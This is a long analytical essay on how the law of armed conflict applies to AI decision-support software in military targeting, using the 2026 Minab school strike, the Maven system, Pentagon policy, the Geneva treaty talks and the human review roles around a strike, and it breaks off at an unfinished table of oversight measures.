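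If doubt remains, the protocol requires attackers to treat the person as a civilian and to presume that a building such as a school, a home or a place of worship is not serving a military purpose. It does not specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol, the government declared that the rule for people applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. Because the protocol sets no numerical threshold, a commander might be tempted to order that a confidence score of 90 per cent be treated as certainty.

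An officer who approves 1,000 names from a list with 90 per cent precision can expect about 100 of them to be wrong, but does not know which ones. Any single name is probably correct, so each approval looks reasonable. But the presumption of civilian status applies to each person separately, so somebody has to look for evidence about that person before the officer can say that no real doubt remains. The score also does not show how easily the doubt could be removed. If one new photograph would settle whether a building is still a barracks, a 90 per cent score is a weak reason for not taking it.

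### Proportionality

Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. It prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander could reasonably have expected beforehand, not by the harm that resulted.

Software can improve the estimate of civilian harm by calculating how many people are probably in a building, how far fragments will fly and whether a smaller bomb would be enough. But a single number can hide uncertainty. A prediction of five civilian deaths might mean that five people are certainly inside, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that fifty people are sheltering in the basement. In the second case, waiting an hour for another drone to pass over could prevent fifty deaths or show that the basement is empty.

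No program can determine how much military advantage justifies how many civilian deaths. The law sets no ratio between them, and a target's military value can change quickly. A bridge may matter a great deal on the eve of an offensive and hardly at all a week later. Anyone who invented a ratio and entered it as a weight in the software would be making the proportionality judgement for every target at once, probably without knowing what any of the targets were.

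Armed forces also set numerical limits on expected civilian deaths, with very different effects. Under US doctrine, if the estimate exceeds a set level, someone more senior has to reconsider the decision. Israeli officers told +972 that they were allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and by their account this allowance worked as permission to go ahead without further thought.

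### Precautions and "everything feasible"

The protocol requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If a drone loses its radio link, the officer who launched it can meet the duty to cancel only through limits set before launch.

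UN News' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that missiles released clouds of tungsten pellets over a sports complex and nearby homes in the Iranian town of Lamerd on the first day of the war, killing 22 civilians. Lawfare's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* says the UN investigators considered the attack disproportionate because the weapon chosen scatters fragments over a wide area. Software that matches weapons to targets would need data on what surrounds the target, and a planner would need to ask whether it had that data.

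What the law requires of a decision-maker depends mostly on what is "feasible". A 1996 international protocol on landmines defines feasible precautions as those practicable or practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. An infantry officer under fire may be able to check only what is in front of the platoon, while staff planning the first day of a war against fixed sites have satellites, archives, lawyers and often months to prepare.

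Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that if software shapes the choice of a target, the duty to verify covers the software too. Commanders who attack from a distance have always relied on other people's reports and been responsible for judging how reliable those reports were. A recommendation from Maven is another such report, so a commander needs to know how old the data behind it are and how often Maven has been wrong in similar conditions.

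This is a sensible extension of an old rule, but few commanders can examine a model themselves, so someone has to test it first and give them the results in a form they can use. States that have joined the protocol must review the legality of new weapons and new "means and methods" of warfare before using them. Lawyers still debate whether decision support software belongs in either category, so a state could review a missile without reviewing the program that picks its target.

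### Whether scores displace legal judgement

Some critics would object to decision-support software even if its data were better. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examined reports of how Israel used such software in Gaza. They argue that it has wrongly been considered harmless because a person acts last. By then the software may have found, selected and nominated the target, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

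In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, published in the International Review of the Red Cross, Jessica Dorsey (2026) traces what she calls "quantification logics" from the Vietnam War to present-day AI. She argues that commanders who rely too much on computational models may stop making the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires, and may come to see civilian harm as normal. In her view, they must exhaust every precaution both before and while they weigh civilian harm against military advantage. An officer who sees an acceptable casualty estimate should still ask whether the attack could take place at night, when the building is empty.

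Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an officer who cannot see how unreliable an output is ends up applying the law to a picture of the situation that the officer cannot test. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states can guarantee, among other things, that the systems are predictable and stay within their users' mental capacity.

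Experiments on whether officers defer to numbers have had mixed results so far. The Israeli soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* were more reluctant to approve a strike when the information came from software. But when there is no time to find other evidence, a score can displace an officer's judgement even if the officer distrusts the score.

A harder objection for the critics to answer is that the judgement they want to protect is not very consistent. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues asked experts, including military officers, how much civilian harm particular attacks could justify, and the answers to the same case varied widely. If two commanders would accept very different numbers of deaths for the same target, an honest estimate of how many people are inside at least gives them the same starting point. Dorsey's own history also shows that armies used casualty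 formulas long before AI, so a moratorium on AI would leave the older formulas in place.

The argument about speed is stronger. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on circumstances but says that an army cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. Suppose ten teams can properly verify 150 targets a day and new software nominates 1,000. On this reading, the army may lawfully attack about 150 of them that day and must hire more reviewers to attack more.

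The law already allows for urgency, because military considerations count towards which precautions are feasible. Commanders could argue that they often have good reasons to hurry. A first wave of strikes that destroys air defences may save aircrews and shorten a war, and a missile launcher can move before a review is finished. Such considerations count for much less when the target is a fixed building that has been on a list for years, since the attacker chose the day of the attack and could have checked the building at any time before it.

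### When ignoring a tool could be unlawful

Supporters of decision support can also appeal to the duty of precaution. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN's war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence and ensure that their forces use the available technical means to identify targets. Völkerrechtsblog cites this as part of the duty to verify. Suppose a headquarters has a program that would catch eight of ten mislabelled sites on a target list but would add six hours of work. A commander with months to plan would struggle to explain why using it was not feasible.

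The argument for a legal duty to rely on such a tool depends on knowing that it works. Nobody can have that duty if the program's error rate is unknown, and Human Rights Watch complains that armed forces are adopting such systems faster than anyone can test them.

What the law requires also depends on whether the tool finds targets or checks them. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to spare civilians but never requires them to attack anybody. An officer may therefore break this law by ignoring a program's warning that a barracks has become a school, but not by ignoring its suggestion of a new target. Software that suggests a less harmful way to gain a similar advantage is a partial exception, because attackers who have a choice must take the option that endangers civilians least. Otherwise, the duty of precaution supports using software to check a target list much more than using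 it to add targets.

### What a commander should have checked at Minab

The Minab strike is the most closely examined test of these rules so far. Just Security considers it difficult to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible. Staff could have discovered from unclassified images that the building had become a school.

Staff could have made the necessary checks in ordinary ways, by looking at the date of the database entry, comparing the entry with a recent image and searching for the address online. According to New York Times reporting that Völkerrechtsblog cites, officers are already supposed to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency when the Defense Intelligence Agency's information is out of date. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

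A commander with 1,000 targets cannot personally look up each address, and the law does not require it. But a reasonable commander would have asked how old the intelligence on the fixed sites was, who had rechecked it, and which sites nobody had rechecked. Asking these questions about the whole list takes a few minutes. If staff answered that Maven would have flagged any stale entries, the commander should have asked how they knew.

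Just Security also asks what happened between one missile and the next. It reports three strikes on the school compound, the second on a prayer room where the principal had moved the children. Other reporting counts two missiles. If anyone saw the result of the first missile before launching the next, the duty of constant care required them to reassess the attack. If the attackers launched the missiles together, with no chance to reassess, investigators should ask why that was necessary against fixed buildings.

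Even with a correct label, planners could lawfully have attacked the Revolutionary Guard's naval buildings next door, but only if they avoided excessive harm to the children in the school, perhaps by using a smaller weapon or striking after school hours. Because the label was wrong, the question of how to limit harm to the children did not arise.

Iran also had legal duties to the civilians under its control. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, notes that an inquiry may find that the Iranian authorities failed to take feasible precautions to protect them. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violation does not release the other from its own duties, so such a finding could add Iranian authorities to those at fault but could not clear the Americans.

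### Violation and war crime

A violation of the law of armed conflict is not automatically a war crime. The difference lies mostly in what someone knew or intended.

| Kind of responsibility | What has to be shown | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| State's breach of the duty of precaution | The force did not do what was feasible to verify the target | The state, which owes compensation |
| War crime of intentionally attacking a civilian object, under the Rome Statute | The person meant to attack a civilian object | An individual |
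| Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military code | The person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it | An individual in uniform |

According to Just Security, a breach of the duty to take precautions is likely, but a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is unlikely. An error that began with an old database entry falls well short of intent if nobody in the chain knew about the school. Even for a breach of the rule of distinction, the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful as a defence, though an honest belief would not be enough if the staff had no reasonable basis for it.

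In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission said the failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence, because the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Lawyers call this recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk.

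Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the fact-finding mission's reasoning on the war crime, although its author has no doubt that all sides in the conflict committed war crimes. Lawfare's analysis is more sympathetic but says the mission could have done more to make a convincing case.

The mission's finding has two weak points. First, it called the attack indiscriminate, a word that usually describes bombing a whole district or firing a weapon that nobody can aim. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* instead describes a precise and direct attack on a building that someone had failed to check. Second, the mission needed evidence that particular people knew of the risk. General knowledge that some entries in a huge database are old is some evidence of this, but it is much weaker than a warning about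 this list that a commander read and dismissed. If the Pentagon's inquiry confirms the report that senior commanders bypassed such warnings, the case for recklessness becomes much stronger.

The mission wrote that it had received no answers from the United States and had not seen the American inquiry. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is also lower than the one a criminal court would apply. The finding is therefore best read as a serious accusation that the Pentagon could answer by publishing what its commanders knew.

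Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law cannot give the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. That is true of the Minab strike, where almost every legal question depends on what people knew beforehand. Nearly nine months after the strike, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) was still examining the available evidence on whether it had broken the law.

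### Who answers for a shared error

Just Security says that the Defense Intelligence Agency, Central Command's targeting officers, its military lawyers and the approving commander shared the duty to verify. Each could reasonably say that someone else had already checked. A lawyer who reviewed the target would have worked from the same outdated classification, so the review could have followed every rule and still missed the error.

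No one stood trial for NATO's accidental bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and outdated maps and databases did not reveal the mistake. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign thought that the aircrew bore no responsibility and that it would be wrong to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for incorrect information from another agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, and the United States paid compensation to China and the victims' families.

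Software makes this kind of defence easier because it adds another party that supplied the information. The program cannot stand trial, and its maker can say, as Palantir did about Minab, that it is not responsible for the underlying data. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can make matters worse even when it did not create the faulty intelligence, because it speeds up decisions based on that intelligence and leaves fewer chances to verify it. It may later turn out that noticing the fault was no one's job.

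Just Security considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge, since a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But the prosecutor would have to tie the failure to a particular person, and Article 92 covers only people in uniform, which excludes the many intelligence analysts who are civilians and the civilian engineers who maintain Maven. It would also be unfair to charge a junior officer for trusting a list that everyone else trusted if the command had built a process in which nobody rechecked old entries.

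Command responsibility lets courts punish leaders for their subordinates' war crimes, but if each subordinate was merely careless, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

The state remains responsible even if no individual is. The UN mission urged the United States to pay full compensation to the victims. States must also investigate credible allegations of war crimes. UN Special Rapporteurs (2026), independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, raised this duty in a letter to the US government in July. Armed forces could make responsibility clearer before the next war by assigning each fixed target to a named person who must confirm its status. Both that person and a court would then know who had the duty.

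### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The US requirement for "appropriate" human judgement does not mean that a person must approve every attack, though many people read it that way. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons, tasks and situations. An officer may exercise judgement by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then attacks several targets on its own. The requirement also concerns design, so a weapon can meet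 it by allowing a person to exercise judgement, even if a tired crew then approves everything.

The directive also requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Testing must be realistic, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. A weapon should finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it should stop or request new instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the rules exempt some human-supervised defensive systems and allow waivers for urgent military need.

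The directive applies only to weapons. Maven falls outside it because it recommends targets but does not fire at them, so no senior official has to review it as an autonomous weapon before a command starts using it to rank targets. A drone that selects its own targets could therefore go through two reviews at the top of the Pentagon, while a program that helps choose thousands of targets for other weapons goes through neither. An article in Just Security argued against overhauling the Pentagon's definitions. Even a perfect definition of an autonomous weapon would leave this gap, because software like Maven plainly is not one.

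The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 comes closer to filling that gap, because it covers the use of AI in choosing targets. But doctrine guides how staff work, and commanders can depart from it when they judge that circumstances require it.

### The January 2026 strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the current direction in a strategy of 9 January 2026, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*. Völkerrechtsblog quotes him promising to remove bureaucratic barriers and make the armed forces an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding imperfect systems. It also directs officials to include a term in AI service contracts that lets the military put the services to "any lawful use".

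This phrase led to the dispute with Anthropic, whose language model Claude was already running inside Maven. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the company's contract to keep excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon said that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. When Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

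The Pentagon has a fair point about who should decide. Voters did not choose Anthropic's management, and a general cannot plan a campaign around terms of service that a company may change. But "any lawful use" rules out only what the law prohibits, and the Pentagon's own directive does not specify how much human judgement is required. An engineer who knows how often a model fails also has good reason to refuse to let it choose targets alone, just as a manufacturer may refuse to certify an aircraft for a particular use.

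Anthropic's exception would have changed little about the war in Iran. It covered weapons that select and attack targets without a person, so using the software to help officers rank targets was permitted. Officers were already using it for the earlier steps of an attack when the company and the government argued over the last one.

### Proposals for a minimum in US law

Some members of Congress want to set a minimum level of human involvement in statute, because the next defence secretary can change a policy directive and a contract's terms apply only while the Pentagon uses that supplier. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. It would also limit domestic surveillance and the use of AI in launching nuclear weapons.

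In the defence act for 2025, Congress states as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear launches are the easiest case for requiring human action, because they would be extremely rare and nobody would gain much by removing the person from the process.

The rule would be harder to write for ordinary targeting, because it would have to define "authorisation". If approving a class of targets for the next two hours counts, most autonomous weapons would comply. If each target needs approval, the law would forbid some defences against incoming missiles unless it exempted them. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would at least avoid this vagueness.

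None of these rules would have applied to the Minab strike because, as far as anyone knows, people authorised the missiles. A law aimed at that failure would have to cover decision support. It might, for example, forbid an attack on a fixed site unless someone had confirmed within the previous month what the site was used for, and require a record of who confirmed it. Commanders would probably find this more burdensome than a ban on killing without human authorisation, because it would slow attacks they carry out now.

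### Meaningful human control and the Geneva talks

Campaigners and many governments use a different phrase, "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 popularised it in 2013 to make clear that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is not in control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, used the phrase again in *Autonomous weapons* (18 November 2026), warning states to act now to preserve such control.

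The word "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", but it sets a minimum level of control. An army can decide that almost no human judgement is appropriate for a particular weapon, whereas control that falls too low is no longer meaningful. Human Rights Watch makes the term more specific by requiring that the speed and scale of operations stay within what users can handle mentally. This could be tested by planting errors and measuring how many reviewers catch at different speeds. If they caught 80 per cent at ten targets an hour but only 20 per cent at a hundred, a hundred would be too many.

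States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. By 2025 an expert group's draft text combined both traditions in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 was due to decide what to do with the draft.

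Halfway through the week of talks, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

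The talks on a binding mandate collapsed early on 21 November. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not create any legal obligations. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding. Ziegler (2026) also presents the outcome as limited in the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

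Accounts differ on who stopped the treaty mandate. The Guardian's report emphasises Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. Either country could have stopped it alone, so persuading one would not have been enough.

According to the Guardian, the convention has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years, although a protocol added in 2003 deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Those treaties bind only the states that join them, and Russia and the United States joined neither. A ban that the main producers did not join might still stigmatise autonomous weapons, but it would not control the drones used in the war in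 Ukraine.

Success in Geneva would also have left Lavender, Gospel and Maven untouched, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons.

### Declarations, exchanges and summits

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision-support systems for commanders as well as weapons. It says that people who use or approve such systems should have enough training to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This provision is closer to the problem at Minab than anything in Directive 3000.09. But the declaration is not binding, and it does not say who checks the training.

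Human Rights Watch thinks that declarations of this kind, including those from a series of summits on responsible military AI, can do harm because abstract talk of "responsibility" may make states' existing duties under international law sound optional. A government could indeed endorse the declaration and treat the matter as closed. But officers and legislators can still quote it when they ask a ministry how it trains its staff.

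In December 2025, the UN General Assembly also called for informal exchanges on AI in the military domain, and governments and outside groups met for them in Geneva in June 2026. There, Human Rights Watch called for its proposed moratorium, transparency about how armies use AI, and discussion of how precautions in attack apply to it. Such meetings cannot create obligations, but they can cover target nomination, which the weapons talks leave out.

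The United States and China have begun to discuss the subject directly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that China, in its account of the talks, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

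In an earlier understanding, which both governments published, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but is weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

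## The oversight jobs that remain

Whether people control a strike or are merely involved in it depends on several jobs, and the officer who approves the attack does only one of them. Some of the others are finished months earlier, and some begin after the missile lands.

### Before the system is in use

Testers get the clearest view of the software, because they run it on cases with known answers and can count its mistakes. They usually have weeks or months to do this, and they can recommend limits or a delay, but somebody else decides whether to field the system. If the test cases come from the same source as the training data, the results will look too good. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* quotes Air Force general Daniel Simpson on a program that was "confidently wrong" because people had trained it on the wrong data.

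Test results also go out of date. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. And results help only if they reach the users. Tests before 2003 showed Patriot misclassifying tracks, but the results did not reach its users.

Legal reviewers read the technical file and can forbid a weapon or attach conditions, typically long before anyone uses it. This job may not exist for decision-support software, because lawyers still debate whether it needs a review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the Pentagon to require one. The reviewer would also need the power to reopen the review whenever the model changes, because otherwise the approval would soon apply only to a version no longer in use.

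The people who maintain the official target database can correct a building's label for everyone who plans from it. They may have years to do so, but they have many entries to check. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. A correction can therefore be recorded where no planner will see it, as happened with the 2019 note about the school in Minab. Senator Kaine's office writes that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A periodic review can renew a mistake if the reviewer consults only the record that contains it. Staff who keep the no-strike list have the same problem, because a school labelled "barracks" will not be on their list.

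Commanders can set thresholds and rules before they are under pressure to attack. They know the purpose of the campaign and can require, for example, that nobody strike a fixed site on old intelligence. Such rules help little if commanders waive them when they become inconvenient. CNN's sources blamed "expediency" for the reported decision to bypass warnings about the Iran target list, according to Common Dreams. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. Both articles rest on CNN's unnamed sources. If those sources are right, the command was warned but had no rule requiring it to halt a strike in response.

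### Analysts and lawyers

During operations, analysts usually know more about an individual target than anyone above them. They can correct a label, ask for another image or refuse to confirm an identification. They may have days to do this for a planned target, but only minutes for a moving one.

The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2*, a set of US military notes on a strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child, shows how haste can undermine the job. The reviewer called time the biggest factor. Those who rewatched the tape could work methodically, while the original analysts seem to have felt pressure to report as fast as possible. The reviewer recommended that senior analysts tell every shift beforehand that "accuracy is more important than speed". This is good advice, but analysts may find it hard to follow if their number of targets and deadline stay the same.

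A military lawyer reviews the target folder and the proposed weapon, then advises the commander, who can overrule the advice. The lawyer can spot an excessive bomb or a missing estimate of civilian harm, but relies on the same target label as everyone else. Lawyers also need to be able to give unwelcome advice without being punished for it. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon under Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers. The firings give the remaining lawyers a reason to be cautious, but do not show that any lawyer softened an opinion on Iran.

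### Civilian-harm specialists

In 2022, after airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria had killed civilians, the Pentagon created a programme to reduce such harm and placed specialists in its regional commands. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* reports that some mapped where people lived and which services they depended on, so that commanders could foresee the wider effects of a strike, and that others worked as a red team to challenge the planners' assumptions. After strikes, assessment cells examined reports of civilian deaths and looked for patterns.

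The specialists could not veto an attack, but they could object early enough for planners to change it, and they pushed back on some strikes, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica article published by Defense One. The article describes a poll in early 2025 in which Hegseth offered commanders three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the first, and two asked to keep the whole programme.

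Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned in a memo that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". It said it needed at least nine and had one when the Iran war began. Across the department, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. According to a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Luján, 2026), the cuts also closed the civilian-harm office at Joint Special Operations Command and took specialists off the teams that develop targets.

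Other reports put the starting number at Central Command at ten. The Daily Beast, citing Politico, reports that it fell to one, and Admiral Cooper confirmed this to the Senate in May 2026. Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports a smaller cut, to a third of the former staff. The counts may differ because some include vacant posts or people who kept doing part of the work under another title.

Cooper disputes that the cut removed the function. He said in the hearing that the nine others had moved to different roles and that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people work on preventing civilian harm, according to the transcript in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. This is partly true, because many targeting staff do estimate civilian harm. But a planner who has to finish a target list has less time to look for reasons to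 remove a target than a specialist with no other task. When Kelly asked twice what the nine had done in their old jobs, Cooper did not describe any specific task. The command's own 2025 memo is better evidence of their value, because it came from people who wanted to strike targets accurately.

Nobody can show that a full team would have saved the school. The programme was new and had struggled. DoD OIG (2026), an evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general, found that 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring and training qualified people, and that the steering committee did not say who was responsible for which action until December 2024. But a small team could have done the necessary check. If it takes 15 minutes to compare a site with a recent image and search for its address, ten people can check 1,600 sites in a 40-hour week, while one person would need more than six weeks to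 check 1,000.

The programme may partly return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restoring it with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported this. But Just Security reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request appears to contain no dedicated money for it.

### Officers who approve and operators who can abort

The approving officer has the most authority but often the least information, usually a summary of what others concluded. The officer can remove a target from the list, ask for more evidence or delay the attack. The job becomes a formality when the officer has time only to read the summary, or has to explain a refusal but not an approval.

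Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a person to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle, and a named individual to answer for each attack. This would take less labour than it seems to. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). An hour of review for each would occupy 43 people on eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a military where Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, although finding 43 people with the right experience would be harder than freeing up that many staff.

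Wood and Rebera treat human judgement as a finite resource, which is a reason not to spend equal time on every case. A radar that is transmitting needs little thought, but a building with an old label may need an afternoon. Naming one accountable officer is fair only if that officer can insist on taking the time a case needs.

Operators who can abort have the latest information, sometimes including live video, but only seconds or minutes to use it. According to the Somalia notes, everyone in the operations centre may speak up at any point, and staff must report any discrepancy however far the strike has advanced. This rule is valuable because it lets a junior analyst interrupt a general, but it still requires someone to trust their own view over everyone else's. The captain of the USS Sides, for instance, kept his correct assessment of the Iranian airliner to himself. The power to abort is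 useless when the operator has no picture at all, as when jamming cuts a drone's video link.

### Assessors, auditors and investigators

Damage assessors can prevent a second strike based on the same mistake as the first. They compare images taken after the strike with records of which weapons landed where. They also need outside reports to find dead civilians, because the images don't show people under a collapsed roof.

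The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that when Airwars tried to send Southern Command its evidence of civilian casualties in Venezuela, the command had no way to receive it. The Army had been building a database for such reports, due to start operating on 1 October 2025, but stopped paying for it.

In May, Cooper said his command had one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. When a senator asked about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, Cooper said the command had not looked into them. Five days later, according to Just Security, he told the House that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing those reports and that only the Minab school matched an American strike. A quick comparison with strike records is not an investigation, though his conclusion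 could be correct, because Israel was bombing Iran too. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran since the war started. The Pentagon's own annual report acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in the much smaller 2025 campaign in Yemen.

Auditors see more than almost anyone else outside the chain of command. DoD OIG cites a 1978 law that gives it access to staff and records, and it can spend a year or more on a subject. But it can only make recommendations. When it asked for a plan to comply with the laws on civilian harm, Colby replied that the department did not need one, and the recommendation remains unresolved. The public also cannot always read an audit. DoD OIG's February 2026 advisory on targeting practices contains classified information and has no redacted version. Its new evaluation of how Southern Command selects targets may be more open.

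Investigators have months to question witnesses, demand logs and establish who knew what. They can recommend punishment or repairs to the system, but the public learns the findings only if someone releases them. A source told CNN that officials understood within days how the Minab mistake had happened. The Jerusalem Post reports that the military delayed an intelligence review related to the strike. The staff left at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center, its central office for this work, may not investigate such major incidents, two defence officials told The Intercept. By contrast, the inquiry into the Vincennes was public within two months of the shootdown.

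### Software as a second check

While the Pentagon was cutting specialists, it was building software to do some of their work. The Civilian Protection Center, which fell from 40 people to nine in 2025, developed an AI assistant that gathers information about civilians in an area. In an Army exercise it reportedly shortened assessments by 97 per cent, which would cut a five-hour assessment to nine minutes. The published account gives no figure for accuracy. Such a tool could let a small staff complete far more assessments, but summarizing the available data quickly is different from questioning whether the data are right, as a colleague might.

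According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

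Erfan quotes Palantir's description of the new functions, which look for facts that would disqualify a target and for errors "that human review missed". Both accounts appear to rely on Bloomberg, so they are effectively one source, and part of it is Palantir describing its own product. They are credible evidence that the changes exist, but they include no test results showing how many wrong targets the functions catch.

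This is a sensible job for software. A program does not tire after checking hundreds of buildings, and comparing an old label with a recent image and a public map needs little of the judgement that Wood and Rebera think machines lack. The benefit depends on whether the program uses information that the reviewers did not, and on whether the reviewers stay careful.

Suppose 100 targets on a list are wrong and reviewers alone catch 70. Software that independently catches 60 per cent of errors would find 18 of the remaining 30, leaving 12. But if half of the errors are invisible to the software because every source it reads repeats the same mistake, and it catches 60 per cent of the rest, it would find only 9 of the 30, leaving 21. If the reviewers also relax because they know a program will check their work, and their own catch rate falls to 50 per cent, people and software together would miss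 35 errors, five more than the reviewers missed alone.

Staff at Central Command reportedly relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence when it had no such function. They have a better reason to rely on it now, so the temptation is greater. The command could limit the damage by having reviewers record their decision before they see Maven's flags, and by telling them which kinds of error the software cannot detect.

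The Yeshiva World mentions another weakness, which is that Maven cannot correct the official intelligence databases. An analyst who sees a flag can take the school off today's list, but the next planner will still find it recorded as a barracks. Each flag therefore needs to go to somebody who can change the record and has a deadline for doing so.

### Telling real review from formality

Outsiders cannot watch every approval, but armed forces could publish a few numbers that would be hard to produce without real checking and would not reveal target locations.

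| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
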